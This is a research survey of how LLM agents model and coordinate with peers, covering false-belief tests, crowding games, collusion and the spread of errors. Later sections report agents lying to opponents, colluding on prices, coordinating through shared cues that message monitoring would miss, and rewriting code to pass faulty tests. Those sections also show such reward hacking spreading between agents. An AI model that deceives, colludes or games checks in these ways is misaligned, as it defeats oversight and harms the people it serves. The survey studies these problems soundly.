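When agents could see totals, two order-1 agents still earned nothing, but the other mismatched pairs did slightly better. Two agents that keep switching together end up with nearly even totals, which give the model no clear signal. Its choice then becomes partly random, and this sometimes breaks the deadlock.

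Agents that can talk can settle this more easily. The summary-writer could send the message "I'll start", or the ten agents could adopt a convention that the one with the lower number goes first. Depth of reasoning matters most when communication is slow, resource-intensive or impossible.

### Working out how deeply a partner reasons

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's order during the game, called A-ToM, for adaptive theory of mind. In each round it does the following:

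1. It simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and notes what each would do next.
2. It picks the simulated partner that has made the fewest wrong predictions so far.
3. It takes that partner's predicted action as its forecast and chooses the action that goes best with it.
4. It sees what the real partner did and gives one error to every simulation that predicted something else.

This method is called Follow-the-Leader. A-ToM earned all 75 points with partners of order 0 or 2, and 70 with order-1 partners because it failed one round. It seems to start by assuming its partner is order 0 and to correct itself after the first mistake.

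Two A-ToM agents that both use Follow-the-Leader earn nothing. Each begins by expecting the other to switch, so both stay. The order-1 simulation correctly predicted that the other would stay, so it now has the fewest errors. Each agent therefore expects the other to stay, and both switch. All three simulations then have one error each, and the cycle starts again.

A second version uses Hedge, which picks a simulation at random, with higher odds for the more accurate ones. Each simulation starts with a weight of 1, and every error multiplies its weight by 1/*e*, or about 0.37. If only the order-1 simulation is wrong in the first round, its chance of being picked falls from 33% to 16%, and the other two rise to 42% each. Two Hedge agents soon make different choices because they draw at random, and they earned 68 points together. Hedge did slightly worse than Follow-the-Leader with partners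 of order 0 or 2.

In a game with three letters instead of two, a mismatch mattered much less. Agents of orders 0 and 2 earned 64 to 66 points, while one pairing of orders 1 and 2 earned only 47. With three letters, an agent has two good replies to any choice, so it can coordinate by luck. Mu and colleagues also made the model's choices more random in this test, so the improvement could come from the extra letter or the added randomness. Either way, the problem seems worst for predictable agents with few good options.

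### Knowing when to drop a plan

An agent can infer that its partner has changed goals and still keep following a plan that no longer makes sense. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) introduces BayesBeliefAgent, which is designed to avoid this. It plays an Overcooked-style game in which the cooks switch between longer jobs, such as chopping, plating and washing up.

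The agent keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing. The starting probabilities come from counting how many times the partner seems to have completed each job so far and adding one to each count, much like the beta score in the last section. The agent works out what moves it would make if it were doing each job, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule as it watches the partner.

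A language model chooses the agent's own jobs, and ordinary code interrupts the model when the partner makes a move that would be unlikely if the current estimate were right. The code checks for this before updating the probabilities, because the update could shift the estimate to fit the new move and hide the mismatch. To avoid reacting to every stray step, the code interrupts only if the estimate was stable and high-confidence and the agent has not just changed its plan.

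Goel and colleagues compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, an earlier LLM agent that does not revise its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, the two identified the partner's job with similar accuracy (79% and 78%). But even when its estimate was right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable job 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

BayesBeliefAgent also chose well when to interrupt its plan. With partners that favoured plating and washing, it scored 1,533 points and changed its plan twice per game. An agent that reconsidered every ten steps scored 1,490 with 43 new plans, and one that asked a second language model when to reconsider scored 1,480 with 119 new plans. Every new plan requires a call to a language model, so BayesBeliefAgent needed far fewer of these calls to get about the same score.

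BayesBeliefAgent did not always do better, however. Running on GPT-4o in the open kitchen, with partners that favoured cooking, it scored 337, compared with 388 for ProAgent and 515 for an agent that reconsidered every ten steps. In a layout where each cook depends on the other for every dish, none of the LLM agents averaged more than 45 points. Agents trained for the game by reinforcement learning usually beat all the LLM agents. BayesBeliefAgent also needs people to list the possible jobs in advance, which is easy in a kitchen but harder when ten agents are writing a report.

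### Predicting a partner's thoughts

An agent could describe its partner's intentions in words instead of choosing from a list. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue that words tend to commit the agent to a single guess. For example, "my partner is going for a dish" leaves out the chance that the partner wants an onion. Their method stores the guess as ten vectors (lists of numbers like those a language model uses internally), which can represent several possibilities at once.

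In training, two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, play a game together. One copy writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the training program takes ten vectors from its internal activity, spread from the start of that reasoning to the end. The other copy learns to produce matching vectors from what it can see of the game. The training does not use points from the game. Afterwards, the trained copy produces its ten vectors before each decision and takes them into account, without access to its partner's reasoning.

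The table shows the average Overcooked score across three kitchens with a Qwen3-8B partner. The last row is the score of an agent that could read its partner's actual intention and next action.

| Agent | Overcooked score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Told to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Mu and colleagues' adaptive method | 98.9 |
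| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Sees its partner's thoughts | 117.7 |

ToM2Vec gained 12 of the 23 points that separate an untrained agent from one with perfect information. It also raised the score by an average of 17.3 points with a GPT-5.4 partner, a much stronger model it had never trained with. That would help agents whose owners use different models, although the training needs access to a partner's private reasoning.

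The other results are less clear. In negotiations between six parties, the share that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%. Sivakumaran and colleagues call this a significant improvement over every alternative, but none of the differences was significant in their own statistical tests. In a false-belief test with ingredients hidden in cupboards, ToM2Vec was right 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the untrained model. Asking the untrained model three times and taking the majority answer also scored 88%. People can't read the vectors, so an owner can't easily check what the agent has concluded about its partner.

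### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Language models did well on false-belief stories early on. GPT-4 solved 75% of them in one set of tests, about as many as a six-year-old child. Critics replied that the stories, or others like them, were in the training data. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could pass the standard version of a story and fail after a small change, such as making the bag in the story transparent. Others argued that a program trained only on text may represent beliefs well but know too little about transparent bags.

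Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Position*: most tests only require a model to answer questions about a partner. They call the ability to predict a partner literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to that partner functional theory of mind. The two usually go together in people, so a quiz is a reasonable test for them, but Riemer and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for language models.

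In one simple test, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. The model gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 point for a loss, so the best play earned 1 point per round and random play averaged 0. Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but earned 0.97 points per round less than the best play, almost the same as choosing at random. A simple program that learned from past rounds fell only 0.08 points short. A newer model, Llama 3 70B, fell 0.24 points short even when the researchers told it what its partner was about to do.

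Riemer and colleagues accept that random play is the sensible strategy in this game between perfect players, because no opponent can exploit it. But they point out that an agent meant to work with real partners should adapt to the ones it has. A tool that only advises people may not need functional theory of mind, but that argument doesn't apply to peers that have to act on their own predictions.

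A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, predicted the fixed partner's moves just 64% of the time but fell only 0.07 points short when playing against it. Testing only its predictions would have underrated how well it played against that partner. However, it fell 0.91 points short against a partner that reacted to its moves.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap, and later studies have found it elsewhere. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. A model may correctly identify that the shopper doesn't know about the mould, but still predict that the shopper will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B identified what people in such stories knew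 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have scored 50%.

Reminding the model of the person's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2%, so some of its errors came from not applying a state of mind it could already identify. The gap also depends on the test. On another set of stories, Qwen2.5 7B did better on the applied questions than on the direct ones. All three models in the study were small.

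*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models, including GPT-5.4, on household tasks. Agents in different rooms had different information and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, no model succeeded at any task in all three attempts, while the models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about what their partners knew. In one failure, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know. In another, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a partner that couldn't receive it.

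That comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because one figure requires success in all three attempts, while the other is an average over single attempts. On single attempts, the models completed between 3% and 8% of the hard tasks. The program that generated those tasks also worked mainly from examples that leading models had already failed. Gemini Pro completed 39% of the standard tasks but answered only 28% of the questions correctly.

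The best evidence that models can act on what others believe comes from *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), which tested 28 models on a choice much like the one Chloe's agent faced. The model reads about people who enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers, then learns who will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that person's team a point, and the model can give up half a point to tell someone what it knows or to ask for information. Telling a teammate therefore raises the team's score only if the teammate would otherwise get it wrong.

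When they had to answer at once, models from before mid-2025 did no better than chance. Recent ones matched a small group of people at judging what others knew, and the best were nearly perfect when they could reason first. Without that reasoning, even the latest models could not tell when they themselves were missing information. (Reasoning models also lied to opponents, which the next section takes up.)

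So the objection still holds against quizzes, but it no longer shows that models can't use what they know about a partner. In Ackerman's game, a model makes one decision after reading a short text that contains all the relevant events. Juneja and colleagues' agents had to notice over many steps who needed which fact, and pass it on in time. Models are probably still weak at keeping track of a partner over a long task, which writing a report together requires.

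Better theory of mind isn't always the right remedy, though. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from real failures of agent teams, warns that some of these failures come from the protocol or the tools, not from what one agent believes about another. If the report-writers' folder left a pointer at the old location of each moved file, Ben's agent would find the right prices even if Chloe's agent had never considered what Ben's agent knew.

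## What happens when every agent models the others

In a group of ten, each agent has nine others to predict, and those nine are also predicting one another. Prediction is hardest when the agents need to make different choices, for example when a server will fail if they all use it at once. If they all forecast that the server will be free and therefore use it, they can make the forecast wrong.

### A forecast that defeats itself

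The standard example is the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who decide each week whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come, so people go when they expect fewer than 60. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

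Suppose everyone expects the same attendance as last week, when 35 people came. All 100 go. The next week they all expect 100, so nobody goes, and the week after that they expect an empty bar and all go again. Even a more sophisticated forecast fails if everyone shares it, because they all respond in the same way and make it wrong.

Arthur then simulated people who forecast in different ways. He wrote several dozen simple rules, such as taking last week's figure or the average of the last four weeks, and gave each person a random handful. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance now averaged 60. When too many people used rules that predicted a crowd, few came. The rules that predicted a quiet night then looked more accurate, so people switched to those.

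Random choice also works. If each person goes with probability 0.5, about 50 come on a typical night, and 60 or more come in only about 3% of weeks. Nobody has to predict anything, but about ten places usually go unused.

### Why copies of one model crowd together

LLM agents sharing a limited resource can do worse than if they chose at random. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve two. If each agent tossed a coin, they would overload the resource 31% of the time. Small models overloaded it 54% of the time, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so 73% of the time. The runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities, so this is weak evidence that larger models are worse. Letting agents talk may not solve the problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents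 in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk and formed social groups, but attendance at the bar still hovered slightly above the limit.

Copies of a model that read the same text have the same probability of giving each answer. If one answer's probability is close to 100%, they all give that answer, even though none of them can see what the others chose.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini that commuted on two identical roads. A road used by *n* of the *N* commuters takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so everyone's commute takes 60 minutes if they split evenly. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average commute was 64 minutes. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and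 switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes.

About 96% of the agents now used the same road. Each stayed off the emptier road because it expected the others to take it, so hardly any did. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the trip took 95 minutes on the crowded road, and any agent there could have cut its time to 26 minutes by switching. None of the ten populations broke out of this pattern in 100 rounds.

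Other models reacted less strongly to the warning, which added about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But reasoning doesn't reliably prevent crowding. GPT-6 Luna agents at the default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the tip.

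Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged 62 minutes, whether they saw the warning or only the previous day's travel times. Some people tended to take the road that had been emptier and others tended to avoid it, and they mostly kept these habits throughout the game. These differences may explain why the groups stayed balanced, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

### Ways to spread agents out

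One remedy is to give agents different information. In groups of 20 agents, the average travel time was 65 minutes when five agents were warned and the rest saw only the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when none were warned and 95 when all were. About 70% of unwarned agents chose the emptier road, but only 4% of warned ones did. If three agents in ten are warned, the share on that road should be about 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% = 50%.

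In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine copies of a model one job each and a last chance to submit it to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. All nine agents saw a record showing that server A, which had been down, was working again. With either GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose A, so the group finished six jobs and left B unused.

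The researchers then put a random number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol tended to choose B when its number was high, so different numbers split the agents between the servers, while a shared number could send most of them to B. Haiku ignored the numbers and kept choosing A even when the researchers told it that nine agents were competing. It needed an explicit rule, and when agents with numbers below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest A, Haiku and Sol both finished an average of 7.46 jobs. Fixed roles would do better, since assigning seven agents to A and two to B finishes all eight jobs every time,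 but the agents would have to agree on who takes which role.

Telling agents to act randomly is less reliable than giving each one a random number. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four agents decide separately whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one-third taking part. Each prompt included a long identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated it as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of its possible range. When all four agents had the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups. Independent choices would have matched about 20% of the time. Adding an instruction to choose randomly and independently lowered the rates only to 61% and 69%.

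Giving agents different identifiers doesn't always help, because many identifiers begin with the time they were created. Four such identifiers made in the same millisecond are nearly equal as numbers, and more than 90% of the agents that received them took part. Mixing models may not help much either, because Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice more than 90% of the time on a set of test identifiers. The ten report-writers would do better to let ordinary software draw a separate random number for each agent.

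Giving every agent the same contrary personality does not help. In a game where three agents shared a resource with room for one, Mori and Johnson told all three to do the opposite of what most people would do, and the agents overloaded the resource 70% of the time. Three cautious agents overloaded it 25% of the time, about the same as well-chosen random play, but they often went without the resource for dozens of rounds.

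Variety among agents can also make things worse when resources are scarce. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents running on six very small models competed for a resource. Combining different models with learning from past rounds nearly eliminated overload when the resource could serve most of the agents, but increased it when the resource could serve fewer than half. When agents could also join groups, they usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. If the agents were cars, three acting together would fit at five charging stations but overload two. This result is weak evidence about how today's agents reason, because the models only predicted the next number in a series and separate code turned the predictions into choices.

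### When the others keep adapting

A correct model of a peer can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. In the last section's letter game, two agents that clashed each changed their choice in response to the other, so they clashed again.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this problem in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

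Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 104, and each keeps guessing the midpoint of the range that still seems possible. They all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 10 and 11, which gives totals of 250, 120, 60, 90, 100 and 110. They are then stuck because ten equal guesses can never add up to 104. Six agents have to guess 10 while four guess 11, and no agent knows which group it belongs in.

If an agent wrongly assumes that the others kept the same guesses, no whole number seems to fit, because 10 was too low and 11 was too high. Agents running on Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles about this, even when they had noticed that the group was swinging back and forth. Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they were reconsidering it more than once.

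Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

### Measuring whether agents complement one another

Riedl used information theory to measure how the agents' guesses were related. If two people each toss a coin, one coin alone gives no information about whether the results match, but the two together show whether they do. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. If the second coin always copies the first, either one shows how both landed, and their information is redundant.

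In the same way, the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses splits into four parts:

total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergy.

Synergy alone doesn't mean a group is doing well, because agents can affect one another without getting closer to the target. In the main experiment, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents per prompt, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. The groups seem to have needed both different contributions and a common direction.

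Telling agents to think about the others made them differ more consistently from one another. With this instruction, the guesses of three agents helped predict how far the whole group would miss in the next round, which they did not do under the plain prompt or with personas alone. Significant synergy between pairs appeared in 18% of groups with the instruction, compared with 37% under the plain prompt and 44% with personas alone. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

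The success rates of four other models, with 100 groups per prompt, suggest that the personas mattered more.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Adding personas produced the largest gains, 15 points with Gemini and 20 with Qwen3. Adding the instruction to think about others then lowered the rate in three of the four models, though some of these differences may be due to chance. Which personas a group had made no detectable difference. The personas may have worked like the random numbers in the server experiment, by giving otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently.

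### Mixed results in teamwork

When agents can talk and have separate jobs, modelling their peers sometimes helps. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, agents wrote down what they expected the others to do. In other runs, they wrote down their own beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions. The remaining runs used both methods or neither.

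GPT-4o kept the city healthy in every version. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only predicted its peers and worse when it also had to write out and check its own beliefs. Weaker models often predicted their peers wrongly and then acted on those predictions. These were old models, and the study did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

In an earlier study, *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2025) had three GPT-4o agents advise an imaginary company on how to invest $12 million. They told the agents to anticipate one another's arguments, added a critic that looked for weaknesses, did both, or did neither. An AI judge estimated that the final advice addressed 0% of the risks raised in the discussion with neither method, 22.5% with anticipation alone, 26.25% with the critic alone and 48.75% with both.

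On this measure, each method helped but neither made the other more effective, because 22.5 and 26.25 add up to exactly 48.75. The paper nevertheless presents this as synergy. The test is limited evidence about peer-to-peer networks because it covered a single business case and an orchestrator decided when the discussion should continue.

It also leaves open whether the advice was any better. Agents that anticipated objections scored 3.15 out of 5 for argument quality, compared with 2.75 for those that didn't, but nobody checked whether the company would have made more money. An agent that can predict a reader's objection can answer it or word the argument to avoid it.

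### Using a model of a peer against it

An agent that knows what a peer believes can also exploit a false belief. In the last section, Chloe's agent moved a price table and could warn Ben's agent, which would otherwise copy the wrong prices. If Chloe's agent wanted Ben's chapter to fail, it could withhold the warning.

In Ackerman's game about people who have to name what is in a container, reasoning models lied to opponents. To lie only when it helps, a model has to keep track of what the opponent believes, because a lie gains nothing if the opponent was going to answer wrongly anyway.

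An agent can make false claims without modelling anyone's beliefs. The AI sellers in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* may have invented product features by imitating exaggerated advertisements in their training data. They failed to limit their lies to what would escape a penalty, which suggests that inventing claims was much easier for them than predicting how buyers would react.

Managing a reputation raises the same question. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the Qwen3 donor that intended to confuse its peers with conflicting reports was planning to influence their beliefs. An agent could also behave well only when its raters are watching, building a good reputation to exploit later.

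An agent may not need to understand its raters to learn where it can be careless. Suppose Ana's agent checks only chapters that contain tables. After enough bad reviews, Dana's agent could learn from its scores alone to be careful with tables and careless elsewhere. An agent with good theory of mind could work this out before its first review from what it knows about Ana's agent.

### Collusion without an agreement

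Collusion is cooperation among agents against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties. Suppose two agents sell the same data to 100 buyers, who choose the cheaper offer and split evenly if the prices are equal. Supplying a buyer costs $1. If both charge $3, each earns $100 per round. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it gets every buyer and earns $190. But if the cut starts a price war that ends with both charging $1.10, each earns only $5 per round. Both sellers gain from keeping the price at $3, and they can do so without discussing it.

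Programs can keep prices above the competitive level without theory of mind. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs learned to do this by trial and error, without communicating. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 also kept prices high, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high. These agents may be reasoning about how a rival will respond, or repeating what has been profitable.

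One way to tell these apart is to change only what the rival knows. If an agent keeps its price high because it expects the rival to retaliate, it should be more willing to cut the price when it learns that the rival can't see the cut. An agent that only repeats what has worked would keep doing so, at least until its earnings changed.

Identical agents might also collude through a shared cue. In the experiment with identifiers, agents that saw the same identifier often acted together without exchanging messages. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that hostile agents could use such cues to coordinate, although their experiment did not test this. Monitoring the agents' messages would not detect this kind of coordination.

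People similarly took advantage of predictable agents in the two-road game. When Ezaki and colleagues grouped five people with 15 GPT agents, the agents kept avoiding the emptier road. The people chose that road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80.

The people didn't need to know how the agents reasoned. In all the mixed groups, they usually changed roads after a slow trip and kept to the same road after a fast one. They also overestimated how many of the players were AI, guessing 63% on average when the true figure was 25%. An agent that behaves like many others can therefore lose its owner time or money even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

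## How errors and cheating spread from agent to agent

Agents that build on one another's work can also pass on mistakes and bad habits. Suppose the ten report-writers use a program that approves any figure with a footnote. Ben's agent discovers this and adds footnotes to figures it never checked. Chloe's agent sees the approved chapter and does the same. Both agents are reward hacking: earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded.

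### When a cascade grows

Suppose every agent in a large network has *k* neighbours, and each neighbour that sees it cheat copies it with probability *p*. One cheating agent then leads to *kp* new ones on average, those lead to (*kp*)², and so on. The cascade grows if *kp* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

If an agent has six neighbours and each copies its cheating with probability *p*, cheating tends to keep spreading only if *p* exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. If *p* is 10%, each cheat leads to 0.6 more on average, and the whole cascade averages 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first. If *p* is 25%, each cheat leads to 1.5 more on average, so the fifth generation averages 1.5⁵ = 7.6 agents. Even then, about a third of cascades die out because the first few cheats happen not to be copied.

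The model assumes that each cheat reaches six agents that have not seen it before. But an agent that copied a cheat has at least one neighbour that already cheats. In a triangular grid, two more of its six neighbours are also neighbours of the agent it copied, so they have seen the cheat too. That leaves three new agents, so *p* has to exceed 1/3 for the cheat to keep spreading.

Repeated exposure, by contrast, increases the spread. If neighbours see the same cheat in five successive rounds and copy it 10% of the time in each, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of them copy it at least once, and six neighbours produce 2.5 new cheats instead of the 0.6 from a single round. The model also leaves out peers that object and agents that stop cheating.

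*From Spark to Fire* models errors spreading through repeated exposure and recovery. In each round, an agent with *m* affected neighbours picks up an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *p* is the chance of picking it up from any one of them, and an affected agent drops it with probability *d*. If every agent has *k* neighbours, an error that starts small grows when *kp* is greater than *d*. With six neighbours and a 30% chance of dropping the error each round, *p* only has to exceed 5% for the error to grow. The simpler rule is the case where *d* is 1, so each agent passes the error on for a single round.

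### Honest mistakes

The same researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions. In five of six software frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached everyone, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

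*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how factual errors in the input affect a team's final answer. Teams of Qwen models answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An error in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. In one mesh team, where agents exchange messages directly, an error in the shared input lowered accuracy from 38% to 8%.

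These results are compatible, because a team can still answer correctly after some members have accepted a mistake. They also suggest that a network without a central agent can still have a single point of weakness. If all ten report-writers read the same price table, an error in the table does more harm than the same error in one agent's notes.

Finding the source of a mistake is harder than finding its effects. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's role in each team and tried to identify that agent. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most was right 43% of the time, compared with 77% for their method, which discounts changes an agent inherited from others.

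### One faulty test

Cheating, unlike an honest mistake, is something the agent has been instructed not to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked in.

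Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report that the task was impossible. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

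GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

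Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. Planting one accepted cheat is a fairer test, and doing so raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

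Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. Most Luna agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Adding a line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent that cheated lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

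Cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, without changing the models. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore came from the earlier conversation still in the agent's context window.

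### Permission or method

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it shows them what the group tolerates, or because the teammate's code shows them how to pass the faulty test, which every correct solution fails. The table compares Luna agents across several of Vaid's experiments.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, nothing about acceptance | 6% |
| Empty record, told that passing code is accepted | 44% |
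| A cheat with no label, nothing about acceptance | 64% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, no general statement about acceptance | 81% |
| A cheat with no label, told that passing code is accepted | 88% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, told that passing code is accepted | 96% |

The statement about acceptance raised cheating to 44% without showing agents how to cheat, so learning a method can't be the whole explanation. Official permission can't be the whole explanation either, because seeing a cheat with no sign of approval raised cheating to 64%. That cheat still showed that a teammate was willing to break the rule, though, which may itself seem like permission. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author, 20% cheated, compared with 7% when they didn't see it. Crediting the cheat to an accepted teammate made no difference in that test, which counts against permission as an explanation.

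Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but that reasoning can leave out the real cause. Vaid also looked in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the internal activity that appears when it reads that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission.

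A rule that takes no skill to break gives better evidence. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier under an environmental rule that the cheapest suppliers did not meet. When the fine for violations was small, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after learning that another company had been fined. Learning that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models. News about peers can therefore change behaviour without teaching agents how to break a rule, although it may do so by changing how likely a fine seems.

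Both explanations are probably right in part. Agents can take a rejection to mean that the cheat is no longer allowed, but they can still see from the code how to pass, and Vaid's agents could run the visible tests to confirm that it worked. Removing a rejected cheat from the record might therefore work better than labelling it, but Vaid did not test this.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on Luna. Each agent had six neighbours and could see their code from the previous round, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 chose for themselves.

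On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to one another. Cheating would be expected to spread less where neighbourhoods overlap, but the experiment was too small to establish that it did.

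Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the rest. But 44% is too high to use as *p*. The number of cheating agents per network rose from about 21 in the first round (11%) to about 57 three rounds later. If *p* were 44%, each cheat would have led to 6 × 0.44 = 2.6 more, and the number would have reached about 390, twice the 191 agents that were free to choose.

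The 44% is too high an estimate of *p*, the chance that one cheating neighbour makes an agent cheat, because it combines agents with one cheating neighbour and agents with several, over several rounds. If *p* were 0.18, an agent with three cheating neighbours would cheat about 45% of the time, since 1 − 0.82³ ≈ 0.45. With six cheating neighbours, a *p* of about 0.09 would give a similar rate.

Some agents would also have cheated without a cheating neighbour. Only six agents in each network, or 3% of those free to choose, could see the planted cheat at first, so most of the first 11% to cheat can't have copied it. A separate experiment suggests why they cheated. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. They may have learned from those failures that honest work would not pass.

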